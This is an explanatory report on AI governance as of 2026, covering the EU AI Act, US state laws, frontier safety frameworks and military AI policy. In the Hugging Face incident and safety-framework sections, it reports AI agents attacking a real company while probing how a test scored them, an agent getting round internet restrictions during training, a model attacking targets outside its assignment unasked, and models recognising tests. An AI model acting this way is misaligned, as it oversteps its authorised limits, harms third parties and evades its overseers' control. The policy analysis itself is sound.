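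This approach works for audits, incident reports and research on reliability. It works less well for a prohibition, which one side may consider essential and the other harmful. Even when both sides support a measure, they can disagree over its details. For example, an audit for bias examines results for groups of applicants, while an audit for loss of control examines what a model does when it could evade its supervisors.

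### How speculative AGI is in 2026

Part of the European draft is now out of date. It states that all AI at the time was specific to one domain and needed trained scientists to specify its targets precisely. Today anyone can give a language model a new task in ordinary language. These models already work across many domains, though whether they will lead to AGI is a separate question.

The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours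 or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Most of these tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate. The trend still shows a large increase in how much models can do without help.

Evidence on self-improvement bears on the European group's footnote, which was about unsupervised improvement in a "very distant future". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. However, people supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. An outside test had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished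 research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

The IEEE's 2016 proposal called for a special review when a system improved itself rapidly. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months seems a reasonable candidate, but a review board could only be sure if someone had set a threshold beforehand.

More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that models could more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. The experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. Developers have since released considerably more capable models.

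Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Definitions account for part of the gap. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that fell short in just one would not qualify.

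In 2026, claims that AGI will arrive by a particular year or escape human control can fairly be called speculative, but AI systems have already become more autonomous, which makes those claims worth investigating. Even the later forecasts place AGI within the careers of today's engineering students, and research on how to shut down a capable system could easily take that long.

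## Laws and company policies for the most capable models

In 2019 the EU's expert group called for regular assessments of long-term risks from AI but did not say who should do them. The EU's AI Act has since assigned part of this work to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, they have had to assess and reduce the risks of those models and report serious incidents to the European Commission. California, New York and Illinois have narrower laws, and the largest developers have their own policies. Under nearly all of these rules, the developer runs most of the tests and judges the results.

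### Which models the EU rules cover

The Act's duties apply to general-purpose AI models. Developers can't easily tell how wide a range of tasks a model must handle to count as one, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training took ten times as many operations.

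Heavier duties begin at a threshold a hundred times higher. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classifies it as a model with systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

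A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would need 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

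Compute is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before they start training. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. Few of the early ethics frameworks applied at that stage.

The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. For example, a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, and doesn't have to count the operations used to train the larger one. Estimates can also be wrong by up to 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 operations may be above the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can revise the threshold itself.

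A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest its classification by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not by arguing that safeguards have removed the danger. The European Commission reasons in its guidelines that, even with safeguards, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing.

The duties fall on the company that places the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. For an office assistant that ranks job applicants, that company is normally the developer of the underlying model. The software firm that adapts the model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly, which under the guidelines means using more than a third of the original training compute. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU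 AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

### What developers have to do

*Article 53* in the European Commission's online text sets out duties for developers of every general-purpose model. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. They must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence don't have to provide the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

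These duties partly solve the problem of divided responsibility, because the firm that builds a hiring assistant now has a right to information about the model inside it. They do little for a rejected applicant, who still won't learn why the employer turned her down.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on. These duties are binding, but words like "adequate" leave almost as much open to interpretation as the old principles did.

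*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how a company can meet the four duties. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

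A signatory first writes a safety framework that lists the systemic risks of its models. The list must include four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far.

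The company then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. For example, a company that would consider a model too dangerous if it could break into a well-defended network in 10% of attempts might set its limit at 5%. A model that succeeds in 4% of tests would pass, but if better tools later raised that figure to 8%, the company would have to add safeguards or restrict the model.

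Under the code, a company can go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and its test results. The report must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check whether the company's summary is fair.

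This goes much further than the European guidelines of 2019, which mentioned AGI in a footnote. A procedure with tests, deadlines and a regulator now covers loss of control. But in the example above, the company chose the 10% and 5% figures and the test. The code requires the company to justify those choices, and following the code isn't conclusive proof that it has complied with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

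The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. It can also demand information and order a company to add safeguards or recall a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

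*Article 101* in the European Commission's online text sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the main duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

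These powers may be hard to use well with the resources available. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. They have to check claims by companies with thousands of staff and far more computing power.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law practice represents developers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may matter more than its own inspections, since employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test.

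By late November the Commission was still asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go beyond questions if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The organisations behind the letter object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify figures such as training compute and test scores.

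### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

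SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model, but it doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A company that breaks its own framework can therefore face a penalty, whereas earlier it would only have faced criticism. As with promises to be fair, the drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as possible.

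*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference from California's law is a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | Main threshold for the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
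|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
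| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European deadlines come from the code, while the Act only requires reports without undue delay. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the two-day limit. The law firm BCLP gives both deadlines but attributes them to the Act. The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 fully covers.

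Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which SB 53 does not. This is potentially the most important difference among the state laws, because it would give someone other than the developer a reason to examine the evidence. How much auditors find will depend on their access to the models and on whether they can risk displeasing the companies that hire them.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In October he named Jay Clayton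 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

The accord has a similar legal status to the 2018 principles, but it is more specific about what companies should set up. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has appointed an auditor. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the company can still decide how to respond.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Both the European code and the Californian law build on frontier safety frameworks, which are policies companies had already invented for themselves. Under its framework, a developer names a capability that could cause severe harm, sets a threshold for it, tests each model against the threshold, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that reaches it.

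Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development for a Critical model, because it could do damage or be stolen before any customer uses it.

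OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls, according to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. It began releasing the model two days later, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

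The framework led OpenAI to restrict work inside the company weeks before release. However, a Critical rating is not a ban, and OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it and judged the safeguards good enough.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulations, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often the released product would do this.

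The result also shows a limit of capability thresholds, which measure what a model can do when asked. The British test measured what the model did without being asked. Two models equally skilled at hacking could differ greatly in what they do unasked. The European code lets companies include such tendencies in their tiers but doesn't require it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A framework also depends on the company's willingness to keep it. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over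 a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if others carried on. A careful company that paused would lose its influence over the technology and leave the least careful developer to set the pace. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing had not produced results clear enough for a firm threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

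Critics replied that Anthropic had known about competitors when it made the promise. A pledge to stop is valuable because it holds even when stopping would hurt the company, and a company in a close race will almost never have a significant lead. The change also removed an example that campaigners could cite to other companies and legislators. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without sharp thresholds, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

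Anthropic's argument about competition is good, but it supports binding rules for everyone at least as strongly as it supports dropping the pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to draw that conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for the industry and governments to coordinate the speed of progress.

Anthropic has signed the European code, which allows signatories to proceed only when risks are acceptable (Samwald and colleagues), so it still has a conditional duty to stop. The company might try to define a risk as acceptable because competitors would create it anyway, but it would then have to defend that definition to the AI Office, which it never had to do with its own pledge.

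### The Hugging Face incident

The first major test of these rules came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their cyber capabilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

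METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and METR concluded that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scoring them.

The most relevant European duty was incident reporting. The Act's general definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies itself out of the company's control. A lawyer could argue that this phrase covers attacks on a model but not attacks by one, though in practice the Commission has applied the duty to attacks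 by models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview for ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents.

The code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report, two weeks after the attack began. How soon a report is due therefore depends on the company's own monitoring, and in this case the victim noticed before OpenAI did.

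California's law fits the case less well. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may or may not have had to report the attack under that clause.

The main consequences came from OpenAI itself. It contained the agents, paused part of its training for two weeks and published its findings alongside METR's. But on 20 September, another agent got round restrictions on internet access during training, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. So a developer can pause training without having pledged to in advance, at least after public embarrassment,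 but OpenAI alone decides when it is safe to resume.

Public authorities moved more slowly. The attack took place about three weeks before the Commission gained its powers. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

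### What the rules still leave out

The attack happened during a test inside a company, and European law is least certain about such internal use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and some internal use counts as placing it on the market, such as use that is essential for a service to customers or that affects people's rights in the EU.

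If a company eventually releases a model, the European obligations probably cover the earlier stages too, but a model kept for the company's own research may fall outside them altogether. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If Astra never reaches the market, OpenAI could have fewer European obligations for a model it considered too unreliable to sell than for the ones it sells. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. California's summaries of internal risk partly fill this gap, but they rely on the developer's own assessment.

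Letting developers grade their own tests is a weakness throughout these laws and policies. The European code requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions for models similar to ones already known to be safe. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that such evaluators were still few and their methods inconsistent. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. That could help a great deal if the evaluators can publish what they find, because a developer that needs a good result and designs the test can get that result without lying, by ending its search for problems early.

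Agents pose a different problem because the rules apply to individual models. A developer could test one copy of a model thoroughly and learn little about what 1,200 copies will do when they can communicate. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it. They list tools for managing groups of agents among possible safeguards, but set no specific test for group behaviour. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents in November as a possible subject for future advice.

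Most countries have no comparable rules. The British government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for broad AI legislation. The EU can keep a model off its market, but a developer elsewhere that doesn't sell there has no obligations to the Commission. That developer's AI agents could still attack a European company. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and the open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

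## Military exemptions, defence principles and company pledges

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply to systems that only armed forces use. From December 2027, the rules will set detailed requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight for software that ranks job applicants in the EU, but not for software that ranks people as targets for air strikes. Defence ministries have written their own principles and procedures instead, and some AI companies have restricted military uses of their products. In most cases, the organisation that wants to use the AI also checks it.

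### The exemptions and the reasons for them

The main exemption is in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online in *Article 2*. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is an army or a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to supermarkets, the system falls under the Act, though the army's own use of it does not. The exemption also covers only AI systems, not general-purpose models. A developer that sells a language model to ordinary European customers therefore keeps its duties for that model, even if armies use it too.

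Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that gives the legal reasons for the exemption. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. Defence policy is also already subject to international law, which the lawmakers considered a more appropriate framework for military AI. Both reasons concern who should make the rules, and neither implies that military AI needs fewer of them.

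The national security exemption is harder to limit than the military one. Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, if police want to scan faces at a demonstration after a terrorist threat and the government treats the operation as a matter of national security, the Act's restrictions on facial recognition don't apply.

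The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights treaties. The convention excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

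The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) explains that the drafters took the wording of the defence clause from the Council's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The report adds that international law still covers military AI, and that the convention applies to "dual use" systems used for purposes unrelated to national security.

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, said the convention's principles were so broad and had so many caveats that it was seriously questionable whether anyone could enforce them effectively. The security clause supports her criticism because each government decides for itself what its security interests are.

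### Weapons in the civilian frameworks

Some non-binding texts go further than the binding ones. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines list lethal autonomous weapons among their "critical concerns". The group warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of military settings in which people give up almost all control. It supported a 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on such weapons. But none of the group's seven requirements deals with weapons, and its assessment list has no question about them.

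UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states. The *Recommendation* states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems," which covers hospitals as well as armies. Few other statements on the subject have had as much government support.

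The sentence is also weak in three ways. "As a rule" allows exceptions, "should" creates no duty, and the text doesn't define when a person has ceded a decision. An officer who approves a computer's suggestion after a few seconds could claim to have made the decision. The United States and Israel, two of the leading military users of AI, were not members of UNESCO in 2021. The United States rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

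### What defence ministries use instead

| Text | What it requires | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence department's AI principles, 2020 | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | The department | Apparently not repealed, but a January 2026 strategy takes a different approach |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2012 | Human judgment over the use of force; senior review of some autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials, with reports to Congress | The 2023 version apparently still applies |
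| NATO principles, 2021 | Lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and less bias | Each member state, with advice from a NATO board | NATO kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024 |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight, training, testing and a way to switch systems off | Each state for itself | Revised in November 2023, with no known replacement |
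| REAIM summit texts, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | General commitments to responsible military AI | Each state for itself | The United States and China did not sign the 2026 text |

The US Department of Defense's AI principles resemble the civilian ones. "Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" means the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design. "Governable" means people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Reliable" means systems are tested within explicit, well-defined uses. This suits a missile-warning system better than a language model with thousands of possible uses.

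The principles cover all of the department's AI, including office software, but the department relies on its own staff to apply them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, roughly halved the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the strategy requires every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". The department could still rule out a lawful use under a principle such as "reliable" if a model had not passed its tests for that use, but a supplier could no longer rule it out by contract.

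### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive is the most detailed of these texts. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department chose the flexible word "appropriate", and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds would need approval from three officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It would need a second approval before the armed forces receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials assess whether the drone works as intended against a realistic enemy, stays within limits of time and area, and can be used in compliance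 with the law of war and the Defense Department's AI principles.

Small design changes remove the need for this review. If an operator selects each tank before the drone attacks, the weapon is "semi-autonomous" and exempt. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision is also exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without legislation. Congress requires the department to disclose any change within 30 days and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislators may therefore learn that officials have waived a review, but the directive gives injured civilians no right to challenge the waiver.

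Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has reorganised around such weapons. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Hegseth had created a post to manage offensive and defensive unmanned systems. By 1 October he had also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command aims to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). With that aim, it will have little patience for a slow review, though it could also give the reviewers better evidence from the field.

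### NATO and the diplomatic texts

NATO's six principles are close to the American five, with lawfulness added. The alliance set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to turn the principles into practical standards, but member states own nearly all the weapons and decide how to apply the principles to them.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Unlike the directive, it calls for senior officials to oversee all high-consequence military AI, including software that isn't a weapon. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the November revision left that out. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

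The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits began in The Hague the same month, with a "call to action" that the United States and China supported. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The commitments had become more detailed at each summit, which may be one reason fewer governments accepted them.

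### Decision-support systems

Decision-support systems fall outside definitions of autonomous weapons because they leave the formal decision to a person. If software recommends a building as a target, an officer approves the strike and a pilot carries it out, Directive 3000.09 doesn't treat this as the use of an autonomous weapon, so the senior review doesn't apply. The department's AI principles and the Political Declaration cover the software, but neither specifies how much checking the officer must do.

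The best-documented case is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the magazine *+972* based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army reportedly knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

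At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong to the groups. These figures don't show how many people the army killed by mistake, because nobody outside the military knows how many of those names led to a strike or what other checks took place.

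The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Several officers gave detailed accounts, but they spoke anonymously, and no outside investigator has examined the software or its records.

In both accounts a person made the final decision, so Lavender would not count as an autonomous weapon. But if the officers' account is right, that decision provided very little protection. An officer with 20 seconds and no independent evidence can catch an obvious mistake, such as a child's name, but can't judge whether a pattern of phone calls indicates membership of an armed group.

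Such software can also help people take precautions. It can gather reports of civilians near a target faster than a team of analysts, and an officer who has an hour to read them may decide better than one without them. The officer's time and evidence are what matter, but the existing definitions don't measure either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports the US military's assurance that humans make the final decisions, an assurance the Israeli military could also give about Lavender.

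### The pledges of Google and OpenAI

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and in June published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

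Google's pledge suited a bomb-guidance program but applied poorly to general products such as language models and cloud services, whose main purpose is not to injure people. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the pledge and the rest of the list, which it could do without the agreement of any customer, court or regulator. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

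OpenAI's policy changed in a similar way but with less publicity. Until January 2024 its rules for users banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January it published a shorter version that still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people but no longer mentioned the military. *The Intercept* reported the change two days later. OpenAI said that some national security work, such as securing open-source software with a Pentagon research agency, was consistent with its mission. By December it had partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defences against drones.

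Both companies had reasonable arguments for working with democratic governments on defence. But their pledges, like Anthropic's promise to pause training, lasted only until the companies reconsidered. Google's employees had more influence over the original pledge than any public body did, but they had no vote on removing it.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic went beyond a public pledge by writing limits into the terms its military customers accepted. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

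The California court found that these limits were purely contractual. They therefore gave a particular party a clear duty, which most ethics frameworks fail to do. However, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms and could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have had to rely on the military or a whistleblower to learn of a breach.

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law had not anticipated.

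Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and, according to an undisputed account in the court's order, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

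Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March under two laws.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its published terms allow the model to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit depends partly on Directive 3000.09, which the department can change. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

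### The case for letting the government decide

The government's main argument is about accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-administration think tank, argued in court that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a secretary or cut off funds. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is unelected, and another chief executive might use the same power for worse reasons.

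It also argued that a commander who plans an operation around an AI model needs to know that the model will work. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* points out that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. If five suppliers each attached their own moral conditions, officers might have to check five contracts during a battle.

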